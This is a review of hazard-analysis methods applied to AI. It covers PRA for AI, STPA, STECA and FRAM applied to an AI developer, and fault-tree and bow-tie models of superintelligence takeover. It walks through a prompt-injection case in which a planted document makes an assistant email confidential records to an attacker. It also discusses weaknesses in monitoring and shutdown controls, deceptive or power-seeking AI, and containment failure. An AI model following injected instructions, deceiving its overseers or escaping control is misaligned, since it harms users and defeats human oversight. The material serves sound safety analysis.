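They begin with what has to change in probabilistic risk assessment. A neural network has no separate parts whose failure rates an engineer could combine, and further training or a new release can change how it behaves. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the job to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. They keep the causal chains and conditional probabilities of PRA but replace the inventory of parts with an inventory of "aspects", which fall into four groups:

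- *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as reason, plan, use tools or act on its own.
- *Domain knowledge* is what it knows about high-risk subjects, such as biology or the security of critical systems.
- *Affordances* are what its surroundings allow, including the tools and computing resources it has access to and the speed and scale at which it runs.
- *Impact domains* are where harm ends up: individuals, society or the biosphere.

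These four groups divide into ten smaller ones and then into about 60 aspects. Each aspect contains clusters of hazards, which in turn contain individual hazards. These are only examples, and assessors have to add their own. They can, for example, adapt catalogues from other fields. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques, includes phishing, which might prompt an assessor to add fraudulent messages that an AI system tailors to each victim.

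For each aspect, the assessor supposes that it reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays fixed, then asks what new harms would become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. It should draw attention to aspects that seem harmless at their present level.

Under each aspect, the assessor also looks for competence hazards, where the system succeeds at something harmful, and incompetence hazards, where it fails at something useful. For reasoning, the framework's examples include a system that devises an effective new scam and one whose misunderstanding of cause and effect leads to disastrous decisions at a nuclear plant. Ordinary accuracy tests mostly detect incompetence. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and it is harder to test for because the system may do exactly what somebody asked. The two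 can also combine, as when a system plans very well but understands side effects badly.

### One hazard worked through

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the next stage with a poisoned document. In their example, a company's assistant answers employees' questions by searching a document library. It adds outside documents to the library by itself and can send email.

Tracing forward, the assessor starts from the assistant's capability to manage data without supervision. The closest hazard is that an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions and the assistant adds it to the library. Later, an employee asks a routine question, the search retrieves the document, and the assistant follows the instructions and emails confidential records to the attacker. The harm is in the impact domain of individuals' privacy and security.

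Tracing backward, the assessor starts from the leaked records and asks how they could have got out. The assistant needed access to the records, permission to email strangers and a reason to do so. The access and the permission are affordances, which the assessor took for granted when tracing forward. Removing the permission would block this route even if the assistant remained just as easy to fool. The hazard also combines both kinds of performance, since the assistant carries out the instructions competently but fails to recognise that they did not come from its user.

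The assessor then estimates each step, conditional on the ones before it. The figures here are invented, for a period of one year.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| An attacker gets the document into the library | 0.2 |
| An employee's question brings it up | 0.5 |
| The assistant obeys the hidden instructions | 0.3 |
| The filter on outgoing email misses the message | 0.1 |

Multiplying them gives 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. Test results can support individual steps. For example, if testers got past the assistant's safeguards in 30% of attempts, the assessor could cite that as partial evidence for the third figure, after considering how closely the tests resembled real use.

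The framework sorts likelihood into nine bands, most of them a factor of ten wide, so the assessor does not have to defend 0.003 as a precise figure. It falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Severity has six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage, the next at 20 deaths or $200 million, and the highest at 500 million deaths. A $20 million leak is therefore at level 1. If one leak in 50 exposed the whole customer database and cost $500 million, the assessor could add a second entry at severity level 2 with a probability of 0.00006, which is two likelihood bands lower.

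A small error usually leaves the estimate in the same band, but an error in the structure of the calculation can move it to another. The calculation assumes that the document comes up once. Suppose it instead comes up either ten times in the year or not at all, with an independent 3% chance each time that the assistant obeys and the filter misses the email. If the document does come up, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, so the total rises from 0.003 to 0.026, which is in the next band up. Wisakanto and colleagues do tell assessors to consider how many opportunities each step has, but this is easy to forget.

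Assessors then use a risk matrix to assign each scenario a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors who work as a team narrow their differences with a version of the Delphi technique, then use the highest remaining estimate. The report card shows the highest risk level within each group of aspects and the highest overall. It also groups the scenarios by six kinds of breakdown in society, such as failures of critical infrastructure or governance. It comes with a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning behind every estimate.

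Taking the highest figure guards against underestimation but also makes the result depend on the size of the team. Five assessors will tend to produce a higher maximum than two, even for the same system. A company comparing two models should therefore use teams of the same size.

When Wisakanto and colleagues published the framework, its workbook was an alpha version in initial user testing, and they had not yet published a full case study. Experts from high-risk industries had reviewed it and liked the way it breaks scenarios into steps, but they wanted training exercises to calibrate assessors. The severity table appears to contain misprints. For instance, level 4 requires 12 million people to be out of work for a year or more, while level 5 requires only 15,000.

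### Coverage, repeatability and cost

The analysis of MILTON covers one road system in detail, including whether traffic reports get to the drivers of partly automated cars, but it could not reveal that the same AGI might help somebody make a pathogen. An assessor using PRA for AI would consider biology because it is on the list of high-risk subjects, but might never think of the traffic reports. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth deliberately, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

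An invented system may also differ from the one that is eventually built. If the first AGI to manage traffic is a general-purpose model that a contractor has adapted, it will lack many of MILTON's links and have some important ones that the networks omit. A list of aspects should go out of date more slowly, since any capable system will have some ability to plan and some access to tools. But *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, the framework's project page, warns that rapid advances could quickly make assessments made with the list outdated.

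Neither approach has been shown to give repeatable results. Hulme and colleagues reported weak to moderate scores for Broken Links, and PRA for AI has not yet been measured. Wisakanto and colleagues rate their own method "high" for its coverage of threats to society and "low" for enforcing objectivity, and they concede that different assessors may arrive at different risk levels. Their log of assumptions would at least let a second team see where it disagreed with the first, which is difficult to do from a finished list alone.

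Most of the work in Broken Links is inventing the system and drawing its networks. The rest is repetitive but predictable, because the number of links is known. The effort PRA for AI takes depends on how deep the assessor goes, and the framework offers 11 settings. The shallower ones stop at the ten groups of aspects. Searching for hazards that arise from interactions between groups means checking 45 pairs. With 60 aspects, there are 1,770 pairs and 34,220 combinations of three. Wisakanto and colleagues do not expect anyone to check every combination of three and suggest relying on known or imagined threats instead. They also acknowledge that a deep assessment may cost too much for a small organisation or take too long for an urgent decision.

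A developer could use both methods. It could start with PRA for AI to get a rough picture of the whole field, then invent a system with proper networks for the riskiest areas. For example, a company that found serious hazards in letting its model control infrastructure could imagine one power company using the model and break the links in that system's networks.

### Knowing whether the list is complete

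Checking that every link in a network has been broken does not show that the network contains every link. Likewise, checking that every aspect in a taxonomy has been considered does not show that the assessor thought of every hazard under each one. Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm. They let assessors decide when they have looked at an aspect for long enough, and require them to write down why.

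Any list of hazards can be made complete if its categories are broad enough. "The system does something harmful, either competently or incompetently" covers a great deal, but it is too vague for an engineer to act on. Completeness gets harder to achieve as the categories are divided into hazards specific enough to prevent.

Comparing independently made lists of hazards gives some evidence of how many are missing. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so perhaps it found half of all hazards, which would make the total 60. Together the teams listed 50, so about ten would be missing from both lists.

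The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are about equally easy to find. If both teams have read the same papers, they may have 28 hazards in common instead of 20. The same calculation then gives a total of about 43. The teams have already found 42, so the list looks almost finished. Hazards that everyone finds hard to imagine will be missing from both lists and will barely affect the estimate. This is a serious weakness for AGI, because a fairly small literature supplies most of the ideas.

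Even so, comparing lists can expose large gaps. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) collected 50 statements of AI risk in one branch of lung medicine from five language models and sorted them into eight domains. Five of the domains appeared in all five models' lists. Claude's list left out two domains, including cybersecurity, which had the highest average impact score of the eight. Anyone relying on that list alone would have had no sign that cybersecurity was missing. Agreement among the five models would be weaker evidence that a list is complete, because language models learn from much of the same text.

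In the pressure tank example, the students who overlooked the motor relay would have put the chance of a rupture at about 5 in a million instead of 35, and the chance of a death at 0.2 in a million instead of 1.4. The owner's limit is one in a million, so they would have approved a tank that exceeds it. More accurate data on the tank wall or the pressure switch would not have corrected this error.

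Leaving hazards off the list can only lower the estimated total risk. If the total for the listed hazards already exceeds the limit, and the estimates are sound, the system is unacceptable whatever else might be found. If the total is below the limit, the assessor still needs a reason to believe that the missing hazards are small. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks, but there are no data to show how large it should be. In the tank example, doubling the students' estimate would still have left it well under the limit, and the true figure was seven times their estimate.

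The report card in PRA for AI shows the highest risk level instead of adding up the risks on an incomplete list. A missing hazard therefore changes the overall result only if it is worse than everything already on the list. However, the highest level does not show how many risks there are. Suppose a system has 20 independent ways of causing a disaster of the same severity, each with a probability of 0.8% over the period. The chance of at least one disaster is about 15%, two likelihood bands above any single scenario, yet the report card shows the same level as if there were only one. A careful reader would find the other 19 in the accompanying grid of scenarios if the assessors had thought of them.

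## Finding hazards that arise between people, software and procedures

The Broken Links analysis of MILTON looked for information that failed to arrive, but accidents can also happen when every message arrives and every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when the car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device and the ferries both worked as intended, but the ferries' movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive the rental cars ashore.

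Leveson began developing system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in 2004 to find such hazards in advance. The nuclear industry has taken an interest in it. More than 60 staff at the US regulator, the NRC, took part in research on using STPA for digital control systems.

### The four steps, followed on a repeat prescription

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI system to manage repeat prescriptions for a heart medicine. Stopping the medicine suddenly is dangerous, but taking it when the kidneys no longer work well is also dangerous, because it builds up in the blood.

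The analyst starts by naming the losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here the loss is the death or serious illness of a patient. Next come the hazards. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The pharmacy has two:

- A patient has a supply of the medicine when it is no longer suitable for them.
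- A patient who still needs the medicine has run out.

Both describe the whole system and leave the cause open. "Software bug" would not qualify because it names a cause, and naming one this early makes the others easier to overlook. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to begin with no more than about seven to ten hazards and to avoid the word "unsafe", which makes the definition circular. Hazards should also be things the designers can influence, such as what the pharmacy supplies rather than the state of a patient's kidneys.

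Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, which in this case is that the pharmacy must not supply the medicine to a patient for whom it is unsuitable. If that constraint fails, a second one requires the pharmacy to find out and get the patient to stop taking the medicine.

In the second step, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The pharmacist, at the top, sets the rules for the AI system, can suspend it, and receives a daily list of what it has supplied. The AI system starts and stops each patient's supply. As feedback, it reads the clinic's records every Sunday. The patient's doctor can also stop the medicine, in which case the doctor tells the patient and enters the decision in those records.

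Every controller acts on a process model, which is its internal representation of what it controls. The AI system's process model includes whether each patient should still be taking the medicine. An arrow in the diagram means only that a command can be sent, and the analyst does not assume that anyone will obey it.

The third step is to ask how each command could lead to a hazard. It can do so in four ways, shown here for the AI system's command to supply the medicine on repeat.

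| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI system does not start the supply for a patient who needs the medicine | Patient runs out |
| Given when it should not be | It starts the supply for a patient whose kidneys are too weak | Unsuitable medicine |
| Wrong timing or order | It starts the supply before the kidney test that should come first | Unsuitable medicine |
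| Wrong duration | It continues the supply after the doctor has stopped the medicine | Unsuitable medicine |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because the same command can help one patient and endanger another. An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists. If the pharmacist checks every bag, the analyst still records that the AI system might supply the wrong patient, because the pharmacist might miss the error.

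Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but this applies only to the categories, not to what an analyst writes under them. An analyst who does not know that the medicine is dangerous for people with weak kidneys will fill in the table but miss two of its four entries.

Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about, and how a hazard could arise even after the right command. For a medicine that the doctor has stopped, there are at least four:

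- The AI system has the doctor's decision, but its rules tell it to finish any three-month course that has begun.
- The doctor stops the medicine on Monday. The AI system, which last read the records on Sunday, sends another box on Tuesday.
- The AI system ends the supply, but the delivery firm has already packed the next box and sends it.
- No more boxes arrive, but the patient goes on taking tablets left over at home.

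In the Monday scenario, nothing has broken. The doctor recorded the decision promptly, and the AI system followed a schedule that may have seemed sensible to whoever chose it. A more capable AI model would make the same mistake. The pharmacy needs a new requirement, for example that the AI system must check the clinic's records immediately before each supply. Such requirements are the main product of an STPA, and the analyst can trace each one back through an unsafe command and a hazard to a loss.

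### Three methods applied to an AI developer

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an AI developer whose engineers use the company's own AI agents to write code. The aim was to find ways staff might lose control of the changes AI makes inside the company.

Carlucci and colleagues based their generic developer on public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and assumed that it had a substantial set of safeguards. They decided against fault trees, event trees and bow ties, partly because control may be lost gradually, without a single event to put at the top of a tree or the centre of a bow tie. In support, they cite Koessler and Schuett, who nevertheless include bow ties in their list of recommended techniques.

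**Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA)** looks for missing pieces, inadequate responsibilities and poor coordination in a plan for running a system. The plan is a document that describes who is in charge, what they may order and what feedback they receive. AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' published material and from laws in force. Where the sources did not say who had a governance duty, they recorded a gap instead of guessing.

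Their model has 15 controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. Across its 21 control relationships they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Public documents say a fair amount about day-to-day enforcement and monitoring, but much less about who sets policy and coordinates the work. Four duties have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources a model may use
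- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53 requires both the risk assessments and the incident reports. Incident reports are due within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have assigned all four duties internally without announcing it. They also found that the documents describe mechanisms for enforcing rules on AI agents but do not specify who writes and updates those rules.

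They also found that a named executive can expand deployment, by authorising temporary internal use of an AI model before a full audit, but that nobody is named who can contract it. Elsewhere in their model, however, the same executive can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is therefore narrower, in that the public record names nobody with the authority to pull back an AI model already in use. This is largely the same gap as the lack of an owner for the power to pause.

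In a second pass, Carlucci and colleagues compared what the plan requires with outside evidence, such as research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. They marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. For each unknown, they identified specific information for developers to disclose.

**STPA.** This analysis used a much simpler control structure, with a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent as controllers, and the company's code at the bottom. It lists six losses, eight hazards, seven commands and 22 ways the commands could be unsafe. All 22 fall under the first three categories. The category for wrong duration is empty because a controller gives each command at a single moment.

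In one entry, the safety team's order to stop an agent comes too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. In one scenario that leads to this, the team correctly sees that it must act, but the company's approval procedure takes too long. Testing the model would not reveal this problem, and the company would have to change the procedure, not the model, to fix it.

A language model drafted about 250 scenarios of this kind. They were too detailed to be very useful, so a second instance of the model sorted them into 35 general types. Several are familiar from ordinary organisations. For example, people assume somebody else is dealing with a problem, or they know which decision is safe but would be personally worse off for making it.

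The **Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)** examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to cause harm even when all the controls work as designed. The analyst describes each activity by its inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Variation can spread where the output of one activity feeds into another. The analyst then asks what would happen if several activities were at the lax end of the acceptable range at the same time.

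A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of mistakes. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If staff become busier and each check misses 20%, together they miss eight in 1,000. A manager looking at any one check would see a modest decline, but eight times as many mistakes would get through all three. FRAM itself doesn't involve calculations like this.

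Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns. In the first, a company's permissions, reviews and monitoring all loosen over months under the same pressures, such as the wish to get more done. In their model, policy-setting influences all four day-to-day activities, so a drift there affects all of them. In the second, the company switches to a new AI model overnight while its controls are still set up for the old one. The other two concern how independent a review can be when the AI system under review has produced much of the material that reviewers rely on.

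They considered two more patterns but dropped one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Reporting this was useful because it showed that the method does not turn every suspicion into a finding.

Carlucci and colleagues found with STECA that no public document names anyone responsible for keeping the policies up to date, and the first FRAM pattern describes what could happen if nobody is responsible. They ran the three methods in parallel but recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, so that each can build on the one before.

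### Prompts for finding causes

The last step of STPA depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, try to make it easier with a table of prompts about AI. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) They take the simplest useful control loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and ask, for each part of the loop, how the AI system's presence could cause the people to lose control.

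The table's prompts about people include the possibility that necessary safety constraints are missing. Regulation may have fallen behind the technology, or governments and companies may agree that limits are needed but not on where to set them. Other prompts concern an organisation's dependence on a valuable AI system and the difference in speed between the system and the people supervising it. An engineer can use the table to work back from a hazard to possible causes, and someone writing regulations can use it to work forward from a feature of AI to the harm it might lead to.

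The table covers a single loop while the system is operating. Barrett and colleagues leave out interactions between separate AI systems, AI systems that alter their own training, and malicious people. They also mostly leave out managers and regulators above the people in the loop, so an analyst using the table would have found few of the governance gaps that STECA found.

Barrett and colleagues regard it as an open question whether STPA can be applied to AGI or superintelligence. One reason for optimism is that analysts have already used it on large organisations, in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more than the executive does. They acknowledge that an AI system may be different, particularly in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive. If nobody can control such a system, no control structure will be effective, but they argue that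 the analysis could still be worthwhile if it convinced designers not to build the system.

For that to work, the analyst would have to recognise from the diagram that the system was uncontrollable. STPA can record this problem, because misleading feedback is one of its standard types of cause. But listing false feedback as a possible cause doesn't help the analyst find out whether the feedback is false. This was Bradley's difficulty with a superintelligence that behaves well until its release.

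Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss.

### How good the results are

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees, STPA found all the causal scenarios that those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent evidence supports part of this. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to the software of three systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). STPA produced more distinct safety requirements but took longer, at least for people with little or no experience. The students did not find it significantly easier or harder to use. The longer list of requirements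 is not necessarily better, since the extra items may be minor.

In the tests by Hulme and colleagues, STPA had weak to moderate scores but identified more risks than Broken Links or Net-HARMS. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared the same three methods and FRAM on an invented workplace. STPA matched a benchmark analysis best, with the highest rate of hits and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, only one analyst used each method, so STPA's better result may be due to the analyst's skill rather than the method.

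Different analysts will probably get different results. Hulme and colleagues tested only whether analysts would repeat their own findings, and two people are unlikely to agree with each other more than each agrees with themselves. The results also depend heavily on the control structure an analyst draws. An analyst who left the doctor out of the pharmacy's diagram would miss the scenario in which the doctor stops the medicine on Monday and another box goes out on Tuesday.

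*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which is about software that adjusts itself while running, suggests a partial remedy. Analysts would derive the diagram from a standard reference model in fixed steps and then complete a minimum set of checks. The study did not test this with several analysts. The prompts from Barrett and colleagues might help similarly if enough people used the same table.

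Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to open an analyst's judgements to inspection and cannot eliminate them. They present their findings as one defensible application of the method, and warn that their use of language models may have skewed which scenarios they considered. Being able to inspect the judgements is an advantage, but readers still cannot tell from this which of two honest analyses has missed more hazards.

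*An outside analyst lacks operating data.* This was less of an obstacle than Carlucci and colleagues expected. They were able to draw a plausible control structure and identify meaningful hazards from public documents. But the lack of data affects the three methods very differently. The STECA findings are about the public record, so an outsider can establish them by reading it. FRAM is designed for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. They say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards or patterns occur in practice.

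They propose that developers regularly publish summary figures on how well their controls are working, such as the number and age of exceptions to permission rules. An auditor would receive the full data in confidence, because some of it could be security-sensitive. An annual count of exceptions would show whether the drift described in the first FRAM pattern was happening, which a description of the rules could not.

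*The output includes no probabilities.* Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not rank their hazards. They argue that loss of control cannot yet be quantified, and that numbers based on public documents alone would give a false impression of rigour. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who have its incident history. Leveson and Thomas object more generally to probabilities. They think older methods describe software and human decisions poorly by treating failures as random events. STPA is meant to identify what designers should prevent, however likely it is.

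This makes it hard to decide whether a system is acceptable or what to fix first. The pharmacy would have a list of requirements but, unlike the owner of the pressure tank, no estimate to compare with a limit. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the losses and giving priority to whatever leads to the worst ones. That works when different hazards lead to different losses. But in the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, seven of the eight hazards can lead to the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code, so ranking by loss would hardly separate them.

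Some of the remedies are easy enough that the order in which a developer adopts them does not matter much. A developer can make someone responsible for each of the four duties without knowing how much risk that removes. Redesigning an approval procedure or slowing down the use of AI agents is harder, and a company deciding between them would want at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is.

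## Mapping the pathways to catastrophe

Analysts can, at least in principle, use a fault tree to estimate the probability of the catastrophe at its top. STPA does not attempt this. Researchers have drawn such trees for AI for about a decade, but Jackson and colleagues find that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative.

### A tree without probabilities

An early example is ASI-PATH, which Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, put together from published arguments about superintelligence. The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has taken control from humanity. An AND gate joins two branches beneath it. In one, an AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. In the other, the AI uses that advantage unsafely. Each branch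 needs three conditions, so six must hold in all:

1. An AI can in fact become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
2. People create a "seed AI" that is able to start this process.
3. Containment fails, meaning that nothing stops the AI from gaining the advantage.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe. (Some writers expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative.)
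6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

In their model, Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. A probability from this tree would therefore not be comparable with one from a model whose top event is loss of control.

The tree also includes five interventions. "Takeoff" in the table means the period in which the AI is improving itself.

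| Intervention | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | On each type of project that could create a seed AI, and on whether developers use containment at all |
| Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces | On slow takeoffs, in which people might keep up with the AI |
| Confinement, such as building an AI that can only answer questions | On whether a superintelligence escapes containment |
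| Enforcement, in which other AI systems restrain the dangerous one | On whether a superintelligence escapes containment |
| Encouraging safety research | On human attempts to make the goals safe, before and during takeoff |

All five interventions act on the second, third and fourth conditions. None affects whether superintelligence is possible, whether an AI would correct its own goals or whether anything could deter it. Barrett and Baum say the links they drew are only illustrations, but even without knowing any probabilities, a funder could learn from the diagram that half of the conditions had no intervention attached.

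They left out the probabilities because many were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have required much more research. They saw this as a reason to be careful with numbers, and called for later work to add the probabilities.

Barrett and Baum were also unsure of the logic in places. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction and a catch-all category. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, all four must fail before it is unsafe, which calls for an AND gate. If the AI needs all four, a single failure makes it unsafe, which calls for an OR gate. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested calculating the result both ways. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the probability that the AI is unsafe is 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR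 gate. Settling which gate is right would matter more than any plausible refinement of the four probabilities.

### What multiplication does to an estimate

If the six conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If each condition instead has a probability of 0.9, the probability of catastrophe is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Each input has less than doubled, but the result is 34 times as large. Two people who differ moderately on every condition can therefore reach very different estimates.

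The number of steps also affects the total probability. If an analyst splits a condition with a probability of 0.5 into two and gives each part a probability of 0.5, the total falls by half. Each part would need a probability of about 0.71 to keep the total unchanged.

**Dependence.** If the conditions share a cause, the true probability that they all hold can be much higher. Suppose some unknown fact about the technology affects all six. Each condition has a probability of 0.9 if that fact turns out badly and 0.1 if it turns out well. The two cases are equally likely, so each condition alone still has a probability of 0.5. But the chance that all six hold is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%, instead of 1.6%.

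Dependence between failures can also lower the probability that both happen. Barrett and Baum mention that an early seed AI might take off more slowly and so be easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe. Suppose containment fails with probability 0.3 for an early seed AI and 0.7 for a late one, while attempts at safe goals fail with probability 0.7 for an early one and 0.3 for a late one. If early and late are equally likely, each failure has a probability of 0.5. The probability of both is 0.21, less than the 0.25 an analyst would get by assuming independence.

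If an analyst knows only that each of the six conditions has a probability of 0.5, the chance that all six hold could be anything from zero to 50%. The analyst can avoid this by estimating the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones hold, as in the tank's event tree.

A Bayesian network does something similar for events with several causes. It is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. Jackson and colleagues favour this feature but warn that the networks become hard to fill in as they grow. An event with six yes-or-no causes needs 64 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of causes.

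ASI-PATH covers only a superintelligence that arises through self-improvement. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a simpler tree with an OR gate at this point, because people might also build a superintelligence directly. If the direct route has a probability of 0.3 and is independent of the other, the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence by either route rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 1.6% to 2.0%.

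A missing route that bypasses most of the conditions would matter more. For example, a much less capable AI in charge of weapons might cause a comparable disaster without improving itself or dominating the world. If that had a 2% chance, it would more than double the total. Barrett and Baum deliberately chose a narrower subject, so a reader would be mistaken to take a number from their tree as the risk from AI in general. Leaving out a route biases the estimate downward, as leaving a hazard off a list does, but leaving out a condition that the catastrophe requires biases it upward.

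### Early models with numbers

Other researchers did insert probabilities, and several took them at least partly from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps. The first three are that it becomes possible by 2070 to build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position, that people have strong incentives to build them, and that systems that do not seek power are much harder to build than ones that do. In the last three, people deploy power-seeking systems anyway, these take over despite human efforts to stop them, and the takeover destroys humanity's prospects. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones and multiplied them to get about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

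*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) describes an interactive version of this argument. It includes figures from reviewers recruited by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose median result was 9.15%. The reviewers gave these figures in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

The interactive model can also draw each of the six probabilities at random from a curve fitted to the reviewers' answers. In one such run, half of the results were below 1%, far less than the reviewers' median. One likely reason is that the model draws the six probabilities independently, so a simulated expert can be pessimistic on one question and optimistic on the next, while real experts are probably more consistent.

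Another reason is that a median behaves oddly when uncertain numbers are multiplied. Suppose there are only two conditions, and for each the analyst cannot decide between a probability of 0.1 and one of 0.9. If the two are independent, the product is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81. The median is 0.09, but the mean is 0.25, exactly as if both probabilities had been 0.5. The general rule is

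E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov, the covariance, measures how far x and y rise and fall together. If the two probabilities are always both high or both low, the covariance is 0.16 and the mean rises to 0.41.

As the modellers added uncertainty to Carlsmith's inputs, the median risk estimate fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. The mean is the right figure for a decision based on expected harm. Looking only at the median could give the impression that knowing less about AI makes it safer.

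A deeper disagreement is whether several conditions must hold for a catastrophe to happen, as in Carlsmith's argument, or for humanity to avoid one, as the AI researcher Nate Soares argues. With six independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 1.6% under Carlsmith's structure and 98.4% under Soares's. The interactive model uses only Carlsmith's structure, though its makers say that people should be uncertain about which is correct. They also point out that a long chain is more likely to omit alternative routes, and suggest a three-step version: when AGI arrives, how hard it is to align, and whether a misaligned one takes over.

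Another forum model from about the same time used a Bayesian network of 11 propositions, so that one cause could affect several later events. It gave a 1.7% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. The modeller, who was not an AI expert, took some inputs from Carlsmith and other published forecasts and used plausible placeholders for the rest.

Even this network treated two related conditions as independent. It gave a 65% chance by 2070 that AGI would be affordable to build and a separate 65% chance that somebody would have a workable design. With no link between them, the chance of both was only 42%. But Carlsmith's 65%, which the modeller cited for the design, already covered whether such systems would be both possible and financially feasible, so the network may have counted the same doubt twice.

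### The 2026 bow tie

A bow tie model from June 2026 estimates a 12.8% chance that humanity loses control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side of the model shows six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The probability of each path is the chance that the threat arises multiplied by the chance that every barrier fails. The table shows the model's central values.

| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance that each barrier fails | Result |
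|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 | 1.62% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 | 1.98% |
| Deception about its goals | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 2.70% |
| Goals that nobody can correct | 0.12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 1.49% |
| Disabled off switches | 0.14 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 2.18% |
| Malicious use | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 2.48% |

These add up to about 12.4%. The modellers also gave each input a low and a high value and ran 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations, drawing every input separately from its range. The median was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

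That interval is much too narrow because the 23 inputs were drawn independently, so a high value for one usually offsets a low value for another. In the modellers' sensitivity test, moving only the six threat probabilities together, to their low or high values, gave 8.2% and 17.9%, both well outside the interval. Moving every input on the left side together would give a range of about 4% to 30%.

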